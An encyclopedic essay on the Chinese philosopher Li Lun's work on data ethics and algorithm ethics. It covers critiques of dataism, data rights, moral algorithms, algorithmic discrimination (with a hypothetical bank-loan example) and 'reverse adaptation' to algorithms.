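# Li Lun on data ethics and algorithm ethics

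## Li Lun's research and the volume 数据伦理与算法伦理

Li Lun (李伦, born 1965) is a Chinese philosopher at Dalian University of Technology, in north-east China, where he is a professor. He writes on the ethics of data, algorithms and artificial intelligence, and edited the volume 数据伦理与算法伦理 (*Data Ethics and Algorithm Ethics*), published around 2019. Much of his recent work opposes dataism (数据主义), the view that we understand the world best as data and that the free flow of data is a supreme value. In *“楚门效应”* (“The Truman Effect”), Li (2018) treated dataism as the ideology of a “data mega-machine”, his name for the large system that collects and processes data. He has instead defended a data ethics that starts from human rights and human values. His other main concern is how algorithms affect the people who rely on them.

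### Data ethics and algorithm ethics

Data ethics (数据伦理) is the study of right and wrong in collecting, sharing and using data. Algorithm ethics (算法伦理) is the study of right and wrong in designing and using automated procedures that rank, recommend or decide.

A single shop can raise questions of both data ethics and algorithm ethics. Suppose a supermarket records everything its loyalty-card holders buy. Whether the customers know about this and agreed to it, and whether the shop may sell the records to an insurer, are questions of data ethics. They arise even if nobody analyses the records. Now suppose the shop uses a program to rank customers from these records by how much they are likely to spend, and gives discounts according to the ranking. Whether the ranking is fair, and whether a customer can find out why she ranked low, are questions of algorithm ethics. They would remain even if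 every customer had agreed to the record-keeping.

Yang (2023), in *Research on the Ethical Constraint Mechanism for Information Value Development*, separates data problems from algorithm problems in much the same way. The data problems are privacy, information security, unclear rights over data and the gap between those who have information and those who lack it. One case is from July 2018, when the review site Dianping used a crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, to take personal information and users' posts from the social platform Xiaohongshu. Yang lists bias, discrimination and recommendations that narrow what people see as algorithm problems, and gives the example of shoppers who complained in December 2020 that the online store Tmall Supermarket showed VIP members higher prices than it showed ordinary users.

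The distinction is not strict. Yang also points out that a society's prejudices enter its data, and a program that learns from such data can treat people unfairly even though its designers did not intend it. In the supermarket, customers who pay cash and carry no card leave no record. If the program then ranks them as poor customers, the missing data has led to a ranking that harms them.

Xu Meng, a philosopher at Wuhan University, doubts that ethics is the right place to begin. In *在伦理之前* (“Before Ethical Thoughts”), Xu argues that machine-learning algorithms have inborn technical defects: they depend on data, they are prone to bias, and people cannot see how they reach their results. Some harms follow from these defects however much care the designers take over ethics, so Xu thinks judging the technology by ethical standards first asks too much of it. This is a fair warning against proposals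 that no engineer could carry out, but the supermarket's managers can still choose whether to rank customers with a program they know has these defects.

### Hunan and the early work on the internet

Li earned his doctorate at Hunan Normal University, in his home province, and by 2005 he was a professor at its Institute of Ethics. His interest in the ethics of computing goes back at least to 2000, when he and Tang Yizhi, of Hunan University's computer science department, wrote the article *“网络生态危机”与网络生态伦理初探* (“The ‘Network Ecological Crisis’ and a First Study of Network Ecological Ethics”). Tang and Li described the internet as humanity's “second living space”, an ecology made up of people and information. They thought people were spoiling it much as people had spoiled the natural environment.

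Tang and Li described several kinds of damage. Spam, rumour and pornography polluted the network, and viruses and break-ins made it unsafe. Useless information multiplied while useful information stayed hard to find, and a few dominant cultures threatened the diversity of the rest. Tang and Li also saw people losing their private space. Their examples, a serial number in Intel's Pentium III chip and a “back door” in Windows 98, are dated, but the worry is still relevant. They wrote that every movement online leaves a trail and that merchants prize what they can learn from it. They compared internet users to people living naked in a transparent greenhouse. In 2018 Li took up a similar comparison from *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who does not know that his whole life is a television programme.

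The first cultural or moral cause of the crisis that Tang and Li discussed was the "cult of information", a phrase they took from the American writer Theodore Roszak. He had compared information to the cloth of the emperor's new clothes, which nobody can see or touch but everybody admires. Tang and Li argued that this reverence encourages people to misuse information freely and to treat its most skilful manipulators as heroes. They also cited the spread of the hacker ethic, which, in the journalist Steven Levy's account, included the belief that all information should be free. This ethic did harm when its followers took it to extremes. The article does not use the word dataism, but the attitude it criticises is closely related, because in both cases people value the flow of information for itself and have stopped asking what it is for.

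For a remedy Tang and Li looked partly to law and technology, and partly to five principles, some of which they adapted from medical and environmental ethics:

- The principle of non-maleficence, or doing no harm, is the moral minimum, and it condemns viruses, online crime and destructive hacking.
- Justice requires users to consider other people and later generations, and it extends to the gap between those who control information and those who have none.
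- Respect forbids treating people as digital symbols that others may manipulate and calculate at will.
- Permission, which they took from the bioethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt, means that in a society without shared values the authority to act on others can come only from their consent.
- Sustainable development requires conduct online to protect the healthy growth of the network.

Respect matters most to Li's later subject. Under that heading, Tang and Li wrote that the moral basis of privacy is people's right to control their own private information, together with other people's respect for it. They then asked whether a company that offers a "free" service has unlimited rights over those who accept it. They called this a form of paternalism, which seems the wrong word, because a company that harvests people's details does so for its own benefit and not, as paternalism implies, for theirs.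 But it was a good question to ask in 2000, before most of the businesses that now depend on such exchanges had grown large.

The principles are less useful when they conflict. If a security team can stop a virus only by entering infected computers without the owners' consent, the principle of doing no harm favors entering them, but the principle of permission opposes it. Tang and Li called doing no harm a minimum standard, but they gave no rule for deciding such a case.

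Li also wrote on other topics in those years. Li and Chen (2005), in *“网恋”及其伦理问题辨析* (“Cyberlove and Its Ethical Issues”), distinguished love affairs conducted through the internet from those that exist only there. They sorted the moral problems into three types and proposed different responses for different cases. Li's *中国科技伦理研究范式回归的契机* is a report on a national technology ethics conference held in September 2005.

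### Dalian and project 17ZDA023

Li has taught at Dalian University of Technology, which also names him as dean of its School of Humanities and director of two research centres. One covers the ethics, management and policy of science and technology, and the other studies the ethical, legal and social issues that big data and artificial intelligence raise. From March 2022 to March 2023 he also led ten colleagues on a project for Liaoning province, *辽宁省科技伦理治理现状与对策研究*, on how the province governs the ethics of science and technology and how it might improve.

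The grant most directly related to his data ethics is a larger one, major project 17ZDA023 of the National Social Science Fund, the Chinese state's main source of money for humanities and social science research. The project's title is 大数据环境下信息价值开发的伦理约束机制研究, or "Research on mechanisms of ethical constraint for developing the value of information in a big-data environment". Li and Liu (2025) acknowledge its support in *超越"反向适应"* ("Beyond 'Reverse Adaptation'").

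The title is clumsy in English, but it raises a definite question about how to extract value from information within moral limits. The Chinese word for "developing", 开发, is also used for land and mineral deposits, so it presents information as something with value to extract. The word "mechanisms" suggests that good intentions will not be enough. Yang, whose own title is almost the same, gives an idea of what such mechanisms might include: laws that define data rights, industry self-regulation, corporate responsibility, user education, and technical improvements to the algorithms.

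China's health codes show why the question is hard. Lin and Chen (2020), in *智媒传播中信息价值开发的伦理风险及综合治理* ("Ethical Risk and Comprehensive Management of Information Value Development in Intelligent Media Communication"), describe the system that the city of Hangzhou introduced early in the Covid-19 epidemic. Residents supplied their identity, state of health and recent movements, and the system gave each of them a colour. Green allowed free passage, yellow required seven days of isolation at home, and red required fourteen. The information was valuable because people could declare it once and officials elsewhere could rely on it. Lin and Chen accept that individual rights should give way to public responsibility in an epidemic, but they object that people often did not know who would reuse their details afterwards or for what purpose.

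China's internet regulator did tell companies and other organisations without legal authorisation from the health authorities not to collect personal information on the pretext of epidemic control. Lin and Chen object that the notice did not specify what information, or how much, the authorised bodies could collect. This is a small example of the problem in the project's title, since officials had limited the use of information too vaguely to settle the cases that mattered. Lin and Chen worked under a different grant, and their analysis should not be attributed to Li.

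### The main writings

Five publications carry most of Li's thinking on data and algorithms.

- **2018:** The “Truman effect” paper, which appeared in the journal 探索与争鸣 (*Exploration and Free Views*), sets a data ethics based on rights against the ideology of the data mega-machine.
- **2018:** A second paper takes up the ethics of artificial intelligence, including “moral algorithms”, procedures meant to make a machine's own decisions morally acceptable.
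- **2019:** Li and Huang Guan defend a “humanist data ethics”, in which human beings and not data are the measure of value.
- **Around 2019:** Li's edited volume 数据伦理与算法伦理 brings the two fields together under one title.
- **2025:** Li and Liu, the latter a doctoral student at Dalian, examine “reverse adaptation”, in which people adjust their aims and habits to algorithms that should be serving them.

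Li and Liu's 2025 paper recommends an ethical attitude, which is unexpected from a project funded to study mechanisms. One paper may not represent the whole project, and an attitude may well be what makes people want a mechanism. Still, the paper does not provide a rule about the resale of purchase records.

Readers in China usually find papers of this kind through CNKI (中国知网, China National Knowledge Infrastructure), the country's main database of academic journals and theses, which also counts each paper's citations. Books are harder to trace, and no library or publisher's record with a table of contents has been found for 数据伦理与算法伦理. Its publisher, exact year, contributors and division of chapters between Li and others therefore remain unconfirmed.

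The volume is also easy to confuse with Li's 人工智能与大数据伦理 (*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*), which Science Press in Beijing published in 2019, because the subjects overlap and the dates are close. Lin and Chen cite the 2019 book for the point that algorithms are not neutral. A page reference to one book cannot be used to find a passage in the other. Li was the editor of 数据伦理与算法伦理, so a footnote that gives only his name and a page may refer to a chapter by someone else. The chapter's argument cannot safely be attributed to Li until its author is known.

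## Dataism, privacy and data rights

Chen Changfeng (2021), in *数据主义之于新闻传播* ("Dataism and Journalism"), traces the word "dataism" to a *New York Times* column of 4 February 2013, in which David Brooks used it to name what he saw as the rising philosophy of the day. The power to gather huge amounts of information, Brooks wrote, came with a cultural assumption that people should measure whatever they can and that data are a clear and reliable lens that filters out emotion and ideology. He thought data could correct some errors of intuition and reveal patterns nobody had noticed.

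In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes dataists as believing that the universe consists of flows of data and that a thing's value lies in its contribution to data processing. To them, a Beethoven symphony, a stock-market bubble and a flu virus are all patterns of data that scholars could study with the same tools. They see humanity as a single processing system, with individual people as its chips. They therefore believe they should connect to more and more media and link everything to the system, including people who would rather stay out. Harari calls freedom of information the first really new value since 1789 and stresses that this freedom belongs to information, not to people. Chen finds Harari's tone somewhere between asserting these views and reporting them, so it is safer to read him as describing dataism than as endorsing it.

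In *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance*, the media scholar José van Dijck (2014) had already criticised dataism as an ideology. She described it as a widespread secular belief that rests on doubtful claims about what exists and what we can know. She observed that people now give up data and metadata (records about a message, such as who sent it and when) in exchange for communication services and security, and that most are comfortable doing so. In her view, dataism succeeds because masses of people naively or unwittingly trust companies with their personal information.

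### Three claims under one name

These writers use one word for at least three claims:

- **The representation claim:** we can represent everything, human feelings included, as data.
- **The prediction claim:** data and algorithms predict better than human judgement does.
- **The free-flow claim:** data ought to flow freely, even when people would prefer to hold them back.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. A doctor may believe that a program reads scans better than she does and still think that patients should decide who sees the scans. The free-flow claim is about what people ought to do, so evidence for the factual claims about representation and prediction is not enough to establish it.

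In a 2016 *Financial Times* essay, excerpted in DataEthics' *With Dataism Humanism Faces An Existential Challenge* (2016), Harari wrote that authority will shift to algorithms once outside systems know people better than people know themselves. He thought this had already happened in medicine, where important decisions increasingly depend on computers' calculations. He gave book recommendations as a smaller example and suggested that people might later rely on algorithms to choose whom to marry.

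The prediction claim is true of only some tasks, and success can be hard to judge. Chen discusses a model that used past arrests to predict where Chicago police should look for criminals. Murders fell by 5% in the first year and kept falling, but critics objected that the arrest records reflected racial prejudice. The fall does not prove that the model predicted crime well, because something else may have caused it, and a model trained on arrests may be predicting where the police will go as much as where crime will happen.

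Chen also describes a British dispute about schooling. Official figures, which used free school meals as a sign of poverty, seemed to show equal opportunity. The *Financial Times* used an index of neighbourhood income instead and found that poor children outside London had not shared in the improvement of schools. Chen presents this as one set of data with two readings. It looks more like two measures of poverty, but the need to choose between measures is also a problem for the idea of data as a transparent lens.

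### The data mega-machine and the Truman effect

Li's 2018 paper compares the world that dataism defends to a machine and a film. Its term "data mega-machine" recalls the American historian Lewis Mumford, who used "megamachine" for a form of social organisation in which large numbers of people work together like parts of one machine, as the labourers who built the pyramids did. Chen, who does not cite Li, also borrows Mumford's term, and fears that data and algorithms will reorganise and discipline all of society.

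If Li's term carries Mumford's meaning, it makes a stronger point than "big data" does. A data company's customers are also parts of its machine, because their searches, purchases and journeys supply the data it processes. The machine doesn't need a single owner either. A phone company, a map service and a supermarket can each keep records and sell or exchange them, and together they will know far more about a person than any of them set out to learn.

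The Truman effect takes its name from *The Truman Show* (1998), whose hero, Truman Burbank, lives among actors in a town that is really a studio. He has a job, a wife and friends, and for years he sees no reason to complain. Tang and Li's 2000 article used a transparent greenhouse as an image of exposure. Truman is also exposed, but unlike someone in a greenhouse, who can see the glass, he does not know that anyone is watching, and his watchers also arrange what happens to him.

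The comparison has limits, since most people know roughly that their phones record them, and no director scripts their friendships. Van Dijck's description may be closer to ordinary life, because her users are making a trade, if often a naive one. But most users still don't know which companies hold their data or how those companies use it to decide what to show or offer them, which leaves them in something like Truman's position.

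Li puts "ideology" in quotation marks in his title, perhaps because a machine has no beliefs. In the critical sense, an ideology is a set of beliefs that makes an arrangement look natural and so protects those who gain from it. The free-flow claim fits this description well, because if people believe that information has a right to circulate, the companies that collect it hardly need to justify themselves. Chen makes the related point that platforms turn life into data to sell it, so the supposed value of the flow is in practice someone's profit.

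Calling dataism an ideology does not show that it is false, since people can hold a true belief for bad reasons. Critics who find an ideology can also disagree about the remedy. Wang Chen, in *“数据石油论”隐喻叙事的三重逻辑批判*, finds ideology in the comparison between data and oil, arguing that it hides the human labour that goes into data, makes data look ownerless so that companies can take them, and supports monopoly. But Wang wants the people to own, share and govern data in common, whereas Li wants a data ethics that starts from rights.

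### Privacy and rights over data

In a rights-based data ethics (基于权利的数据伦理), anyone who uses data must first respect the rights of the people the data is about. This reverses the priority in Harari's account of dataism, where information's right to circulate comes before a person's right to own data and restrict its movement.

In 2000, Tang and Li described privacy as control over one's own private information, which is a broader idea than secrecy. A patient who tells her doctor about an illness has given up the secret, but she still has a claim over whether the doctor tells her employer. Privacy in this sense covers both the collection of information and its later uses, and most disputes about data now concern later uses.

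Chen says that dataism threatens autonomy and individuality as well as privacy, though Li's list may differ. A right to control one's own information also raises a problem, because information often concerns several people at once. For example, a woman's genetic test result contains information about her brother. If she wants to publish it and he objects, the right does not settle whose wish should prevail.

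### What humanism adds

Li and Huang Guan set out their humanist data ethics, which takes human beings as the measure of value, in *数据主义与人本主义数据伦理* ("Dataism and Humanist Data Ethics"), published in 伦理学研究 (*Studies in Ethics*) in 2019.

Humanism can explain better than rights alone why people should have data rights, since data matter only because of what they do for and to people. It also applies where nobody has violated a right. Suppose a man freely agrees to all data collection and lets a program choose his books, his friends and eventually his wife. No company has obviously wronged him, but a humanist can still ask whether his life is going well. Li and Liu later discussed a similar worry as "reverse adaptation".

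Some critics think data ethics should not take the human being as its measure. *Why a Humanist Ethics of Datafication Can't Survive a Posthuman World* (2018) draws on Donna Haraway and Patricia MacCormack, theorists who question the special standing of the human. It criticises an article on digital archives by Geoffrey Rockwell and Bettina Berendt, not Li and Huang's work. These posthumanists doubt that we can cleanly separate people from their technologies and from other living things. Li and Huang's position could withstand much of this criticism, because a person may depend on a hearing aid or a phone for nearly everything and still matter in a way that the device does not. Their position offers less guidance on animals, which also have interests that data can serve or harm.

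Li and Huang also draw on value sensitive design, a method for building human values into a technology from the start. Their source is a 2002 report by Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning of the University of Washington. The method has three parts, which designers repeat as the work goes on:

- In the conceptual part, designers work out whom the technology will affect, including people who never use it, and which values are at stake.
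- In the empirical part, they study what those people actually want and do.
- In the technical part, they examine how particular features support or hinder the values, and change the features accordingly.

Cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, are a standard example. Friedman and colleagues asked what informed consent requires, compared this with how browsers treated cookies, and worked on changes that would let users see and refuse them more easily. *A framework for a data interest analysis of artificial intelligence* (2021) proposes a similar method for AI, with questions about whose interests in data a design strengthens or weakens. Such methods suit a humanist data ethics because designers make many decisions before users can consent. But they give designers no way to resolve conflicts between values, and designers can act on their findings only if their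 employers let them.

### The argument in steps

Together, Li's and Huang's positions form an argument against dataism. In the version below, the premises marked as reconstructed are needed for the argument but should not be treated as Li's own statements.

1. Dataism is the ideology of the data mega-machine. Li takes this position in 2018. It casts suspicion on all three dataist claims, by suggesting why people might believe them without good evidence, but it refutes none of them.
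2. *Reconstructed:* Data about a person leave something out, because somebody chose what to record and why. This attacks the representation claim.
3. *Reconstructed:* An accurate prediction of what a person will want does not give anyone the authority to choose for her. This leaves the prediction claim standing, but blocks the step from better prediction to rule by algorithm.
4. Human beings, and not data, are the measure of value. This is Li and Huang's position in 2019. It attacks the free-flow claim, because the flow of data is then good only when it is good for people.
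5. People have rights over data about them, including privacy, and anyone who uses the data must respect those rights first. The priority of rights is Li's position in 2018, and the link to human value is reconstructed. This also attacks the free-flow claim.
6. *Reconstructed:* Designers largely settle what users can later control, so they should build in respect for these rights from the start. This attacks the free-flow claim in practice, since a system that shares data by default puts the claim into effect without anyone having argued for it.

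So the benefits of a flow of data do not by themselves justify using people's data. The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which does not follow from premise 4. A utilitarian also cares about human beings and not about data, but would allow any use of data that did people more good than harm.

### A test case: hospital records

Suppose a hospital holds scans and notes from 200,000 patients, who provided them to receive treatment. Its researchers want to use the records to train a program that detects a cancer earlier. The program would help many future patients, but the researchers do not plan to ask the original patients for new consent.

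A dataist would approve and regard a locked archive as a waste. The representation and prediction claims matter little here, because the program may well be better than doctors at finding the cancer, and the scans need only represent tumours, not whole persons. The two sides disagree about whether the records should flow, so the argument has to depend on premises 4 and 5.

Those premises support different conclusions here. The right to control one's information counts against the reuse, because the patients agreed to treatment and not to research. But the future patients are human beings too, and some of them will die of a cancer that the program would have caught. For a humanist, then, the conflict is between some people's control over their records and other people's health, not between people and data.

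The result depends on how strong the rights are. If each patient has an absolute veto, the hospital must ask everyone and leave out those who refuse, do not reply or have died. Besides the cost, this could make the program worse, because the patients the hospital cannot reach may differ from the rest, and the program would learn less about people like them. If the rights are weighty but not absolute, the hospital needs a strong justification and must take less data from the patients where it can.

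Zheng Xianjun (2024), in *论数据权利保护的宪法规范逻辑*, offers a way to judge such a justification. Zheng treats data rights as constitutional rights of ownership and disposal, and applies the principle of proportionality to laws that limit them. The test of whether a law has damaged the core of the right is personal dignity. Proportionality usually means asking whether a measure serves its aim, whether a less intrusive one would work as well, and whether the gain justifies the loss. The second question is the most useful in the hospital case. The researchers could remove names, keep the records on the hospital's own computers, tell patients about the project and let them opt out. It is hard to defend doing less if the program would be nearly as good with these protections in place.

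Yang Jian (2022), in *认真对待个人信息保护的社会结构*, rejects the general argument that the changes AI makes to social life are acceptable because their results are good. Yang Jian thinks this argument gets the facts wrong and fails as a moral justification, because it overlooks how the technology shifts power. This seems right as a warning against approving every use of AI on those grounds. It is less persuasive against the claim that one hospital may use one program because it clearly saves lives, particularly if patients can find out what the program is doing and stop it.

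A rights-based ethics can therefore allow the project, but it puts the burden of proof on the hospital, whereas dataism would put it on the patients. The rights-based view still leaves the difficult judgement about opt-outs to others.

### The dispute over exclusive data rights

The strongest objection to data rights comes from people who also want data to benefit the public. Yang Dong and Bai Yin (2023), in *数据“利益束”* ("The 'Bundle of Interests' in Data"), argue that exclusive, self-regarding rights hinder the circulation of data and keep people from realising data's many kinds of value. They would instead centre the law on the interests that several parties have in the same data. The law would coordinate these interests, reward those who contribute and share the gains among them.

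The hospital example supports this argument, because a program learns almost nothing from a single scan and needs thousands to be useful. If every patient held an exclusive right to their scans, each could withhold them, and bargaining with all the patients might cost more than the program is worth.

Ding Xiaodong (2023), in *数据公平利用的法理反思与制度重构*, adds a reason based on the nature of data. Data are non-rival, so one person's use does not deplete them, and their value depends on context and combination with other data. Ding concludes that assigning rights in data will not resolve disputes over their use, and prefers rules about conduct. But Ding's starting point is that a few companies control most data while individuals and small businesses can hardly use them. A company's exclusive right can obstruct the circulation of data at least as much as a patient's can.

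The legal theorist Zhu Zhen defended the rights model of protecting personal information in 2022. Neither Zhu's defence nor Yang Dong and Bai Yin's criticism should be read as a reply to Li. A defender of the rights model still has a good answer to Li, because a right over data need not be an exclusive property right. A patient may have a right to know about a use of her records, to object to it and to have errors corrected, without owning the records or being able to sell them. The non-rivalry of data does not remove the need for such rights, because an insurer can read a medical file without using it up and the patient may still lose her cover as a result.

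If Li's rights are of the weaker kind, Yang Dong and Bai Yin's objection mostly doesn't apply to them, but they also block fewer uses of data. If they amount to a veto, they protect more, but the objection applies in full. Anyone defending a rights-based data ethics has to say which kind of right they mean for each type of use.

A different criticism is that rights protect too little. The law article *数据权力视野下个人信息保护的趋向* ("Trends in Personal Information Protection from the Perspective of Data Power") argues that informed consent does little to reduce the gap in power between individuals and those who process their data, and that protection should instead restrain the processors. This is plausible for the hospital, since few patients could judge a technical description of the project, and an independent committee could do so for them. But restraining the hospital is compatible with Li's position,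 because the patients' rights can be the reason for doing so.

### What Chinese law has settled

China's Civil Code of 2020 gives people the right to consult and copy their personal information and to have it corrected or deleted (article 1037). Liu Zhiqiang, in *论“数字人权”不构成第四代人权*, has no doubt that such rights exist, but denies that they form a new generation of human rights. Liu would explain them within the existing human rights system, which fits Li Lun's approach of basing data ethics on rights that people already have.

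The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies directly to the hospital. An organisation that relies on consent must obtain new consent if its purpose changes, and separate consent for sensitive information such as medical records. The law does not cover anonymised information, but information counts as anonymised only if nobody can identify the person or restore the removed details, so taking the names off the scans may not be enough.

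Property rights in data are less settled. In December 2022 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy that distinguishes a right to hold data, a right to process and use them, and a right to market products made from them. Different parties can hold these rights in the same data, so no single party has to be the exclusive owner. Xu Ke (2021), in *自由与安全* ("Freedom and Security"), explains that the draft Data Security Law made free flow the basic principle for data crossing China's borders, with security as its limit. This rule of trade policy is far more modest than the free flow that Harari's dataists treat as the highest good.

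## Moral machines, discrimination, transparency and reverse adaptation

Li's rights-based data ethics concerns what people may do with information about others. In a 2018 paper, he and Sun Baoxue asked how machines that act on such information could act well. The title, *给人工智能一颗“良芯(良心)”* ("Giving AI a 'Good Chip (Conscience)'"), is a pun. 良心, literally "good heart", means conscience. 良芯 sounds the same (*liángxīn*), but its second character means "core" and appears in the Chinese word for a computer chip.

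Li and Sun use the pun to distinguish two requirements. The machine's "chip" must be good, so that its decisions are morally acceptable, and the people who build and use it must have a good "heart". Both are needed because a swindler can misuse a good program and a conscientious engineer can build a harmful one.

They also divide the ethics of AI into four branches. The examples here come from later writers.

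- **Moral philosophy** asks what standing a machine has. Xie Hongming and colleagues (2019), in *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突?*, a review with the same four headings, describe robots as changing from passive tools into people's agents. If a care robot gives a patient the wrong dose, can the robot bear any of the blame, or only its maker and the hospital?
- **Moral algorithms** guide the machine's own decisions. The usual example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid hitting someone.
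- **Design ethics** covers the choices of engineers. Zhang Xueyi and colleagues, in *公众人工智能价值敏感性的测度解析*, surveyed the Chinese public to find out which values designers of AI should attend to. Transparency came first and algorithmic fairness second, ahead of jobs and responsibility.
- **Social ethics** covers what the technology does once it is in use. In January 2026 China's market regulator opened an investigation into the travel platform Ctrip, partly over its control of hotel prices. Wang Xiaoye (2026), in *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换*, reports that one guesthouse owner compares prices on two phones when he books rooms for himself.

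Moral algorithms belong most naturally to the chip, and design and social ethics to the heart. Moral philosophy bears on both.

Self-driving cars show why a good chip is hard to specify. A utilitarian would have the car minimise deaths, while someone who thinks it wrong to kill a bystander to save others would forbid some of the swerves that minimise deaths. In a 2023 special issue of *自然辩证法通讯* (*Journal of Dialectics of Nature*), Yan Ruifeng surveys utilitarian, contractualist, duty-based and virtue-based positions. In the same issue, Li Dashan separates "first-order" from "higher-order" moral algorithms and argues that self-driving cars do not need the higher-order kind. This is plausible if "higher-order" means a procedure for choosing between moral theories, since a car needs a rule that the public can accept, and legislators can debate the theories beforehand.

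Developers of today's general-purpose models seldom write moral rules of this kind. Zhao and Ren (2025), in *The Alignment of Values*, distinguish fine-tuning, which trains values into the model, from "plug-in" methods, which add them from outside.

### Discrimination and transparency

Algorithmic discrimination (算法歧视) means treating some people worse, without justification, because of an algorithm's output. Xu Meng adopts a narrower definition from Meng Lingyu, in which discrimination happens when people act on a biased output without checking it. This separates the program's bias from the wrong people do by acting on it, but does not easily cover a refusal that a computer issues with nobody involved. Liu and Chi (2019), in *Ethical Reflections on Algorithmic Discrimination*, use the term more broadly to include the stigma of an identity that an algorithm assigns, such as "high risk", and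 suggest that using an algorithm at all may sometimes be discriminatory.

Transparency (透明性) means that people can find out how an algorithm reaches its results. Xu divides it into interpretability and explainability. A model is interpretable if people can understand its structure, and explainable if someone can explain a particular result afterwards. That explanation does not have to match the model's actual computation, so it can satisfy an applicant even if it is wrong.

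Li's most direct treatment of discrimination is a 2025 article with Zhang Xiaoyan, *算法不公正* ("Algorithmic Injustice"). According to Xu, it examines the causes of the injustice, classifies the problems and proposes corresponding remedies. There is little to report from Li on transparency, since Xu cites him only on injustice and the abstract of his 2025 paper with Liu Mengdi mentions neither topic.

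### A loan rule learned from past approvals

A hypothetical bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two districts, Hillside and Riverside. In each district, 60 applicants have a steady income and 40 do not. The loan officers refuse everyone without a steady income, and they also distrust applicants from Riverside. The bank then trains a program to predict the officers' decisions and uses it to approve anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 50%.

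| Applicants with a steady income | Officers approved | Predicted chance of approval | Program approves next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside (60) | 54 | 90% | 60 |
| Riverside (60) | 24 | 40% | 0 |

If next year's applicants are similar, the program will approve nobody from Riverside. The cutoff has made the old bias worse by turning the officers' frequent refusals into a fixed rule.

The bank may not notice, because it measures the program's accuracy by how often it agrees with past decisions. The program agrees with 170 of the 200, or 85%. A fairer rule that ignored the district and approved everyone with a steady income would agree with only 158, or 79%.

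Now suppose the bank publishes its rule, which is to approve applicants who have a steady income and live in Hillside. A Riverside nurse can see why the bank refused her, but she still has no loan. Publication helps her complain, but somebody must also have the power to change the rule. Deleting the district from the records may not be enough either. If the bank keeps the name of the branch where each person applied, the program can learn nearly the same rule from that.

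The bank would do better to predict repayment. Suppose 49 of the 54 Hillside borrowers and 22 of the 24 Riverside borrowers repaid. The rate is about nine in ten in both districts, which suggests that the officers' distrust was misplaced, though they may have lent only to the safest people in Riverside. Once the program takes over, the bank will make no more loans there, so it will learn nothing further. Gu Xin and Guo Fenglin (2025), in *算法偏误的公共治理*, list feedback loops among the sources of algorithmic bias, along with the algorithm's own logic and the limits of human reasoning.

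People also disagree about what a fair rule would be. Hu Jiawei (2026), in *算法公平定义的困境与出路*, contrasts statistical definitions, which measure fairness numerically, with causal ones, and favours the causal approach. A simple statistical test compares approval rates in the two districts. A causal test checks whether the nurse would have got her loan if only her address had been different. The program fails both tests. But if only 30 people in Riverside had steady incomes, a rule that ignored addresses would approve 30 there and 60 in Hillside. That rule would fail the statistical test even though nobody's address had affected the decision.

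Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose a further test, which is whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. They apply it to policing, where predictions from historical crime data fail but a camera recording of a crime in progress passes. An address in the bank's records also fails, because it predicts approval only as a result of the officers' prejudice. Steady income would probably pass, because it would help to predict repayment even in a just town.

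### Are the defects inborn?

Xu Meng would say that much of this criticism is wrong to start from ethical harms and then try to reform the technology. Xu cites Li and Zhang's article as an example of this approach. Xu regards the technology's three inherent defects (data dependence, bias and opacity) as morally neutral in themselves.

The argument that machine learning depends on its data is a good one. A conventional program follows steps that someone wrote, but a machine-learning model is learned from data, so it performs worse if the data are few, poor or unlike the situations it will meet. Xu's example is a self-driving system that practised only on motorways and then has to drive in a city, where good intentions will not make up for the missing data.

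Xu's argument about bias is weaker. To group or rank anything, an algorithm must give some features more weight than others, and Xu concludes that algorithms need bias and can never be neutral. In that sense the bank's program must be biased, but it need not be biased against Riverside. Xu uses "bias" to mean both a preference among data and a prejudice against people, and only the preference is unavoidable. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) accepts that algorithms themselves can be biased, but argues that statistical biases can produce morally important ones. One of her examples is the algorithm that adjusted British A-level grades in 2020.

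In *Towards algorithmic justice*, Mao and Guo reject the diagnosis altogether. They think algorithmic discrimination is socially constructed from past discrimination, obstacles to correction, hidden value biases and commercial interests. Their account fits the bank better than Xu's does, because the officers were prejudiced before the bank used computers.

Only some causes of opacity are ethically neutral. Nobody fully understands how a large neural network reaches a particular result, and Xu is right that publishing its code may not help. But Xu's list of ethically neutral causes also includes trade secrets. A company that hides its model to protect its profits has made a choice that others can fairly judge as right or wrong.

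Most of Xu's objection fits within Li's division between chip and heart. The defects belong to the chip, while the decision to use a defective program, and for what, belongs to the heart. Xu's preferred remedy is "envelopment", an idea from the Dutch scholar Scott Robbins, which limits the settings in which a system works and the inputs and outputs it may have. For example, a bank could let its program approve loans but send every possible refusal to a person. This remedy even needs Li's division, because someone with a conscience has to decide where to set the limits.

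Li and Sun would still have to give up the "good chip" if it means an unbiased and fully understandable one, since Xu has shown that they are unlikely to get that. They can instead ask for a chip that is good enough for a particular use, and let people judge what is good enough.

Writers on transparency disagree over the same problem. Shen Weiwei, in *算法透明原则的迷思*, argues that transparency is often neither feasible nor necessary, and that regulators should rely mainly on holding people accountable afterwards. Liao Xinyuan and Zhou Cheng (2024), in *绕过算法黑箱*, would appoint "spokespersons" who understand both the algorithm and its users and can explain its outputs. Wang Xiaoye, writing about personalised prices, wants transparency to be central to rules that prevent harm. The case of the guesthouse owner's two phones partly supports Shen's view, because a person can detect unequal prices without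 seeing any code. But most customers will not run such a check, and those who suspect nothing will not bring a case, so regulators have reason to demand some disclosure beforehand.

### From obedient machines to adapted people

A program could pass every test of fairness and still change its users for the worse. This is the concern of the 2025 paper on reverse adaptation, in which Li and Liu argue in roughly these steps (the illustrations are not theirs):

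1. Algorithms become more personal and convenient, until they can give people specific advice on what to do.
2. They obscure people's original wishes and choices. A woman who asks an app for dinner ideas every evening may eventually be unable to say what she would like to eat.
3. They weaken cultural innovation and hinder the balanced development of society. Songwriters may all open with the chorus because listeners skip anything slower, and attention may go to the few towns that an app recommends while others lose their visitors.
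4. People live in a fragmented reality and adapt to the technology without noticing. They forget how human beings ought to be.
5. They willingly let algorithms reshape and dominate them, and end up unable to connect with one another. Two neighbours with entirely different feeds may have little left to talk about.

Steps 4 and 5 can both hold, though they seem to conflict because it is hard to accept something willingly without noticing it. The woman with the app chooses to open it each evening, but she does not notice the effect of doing so for a year.

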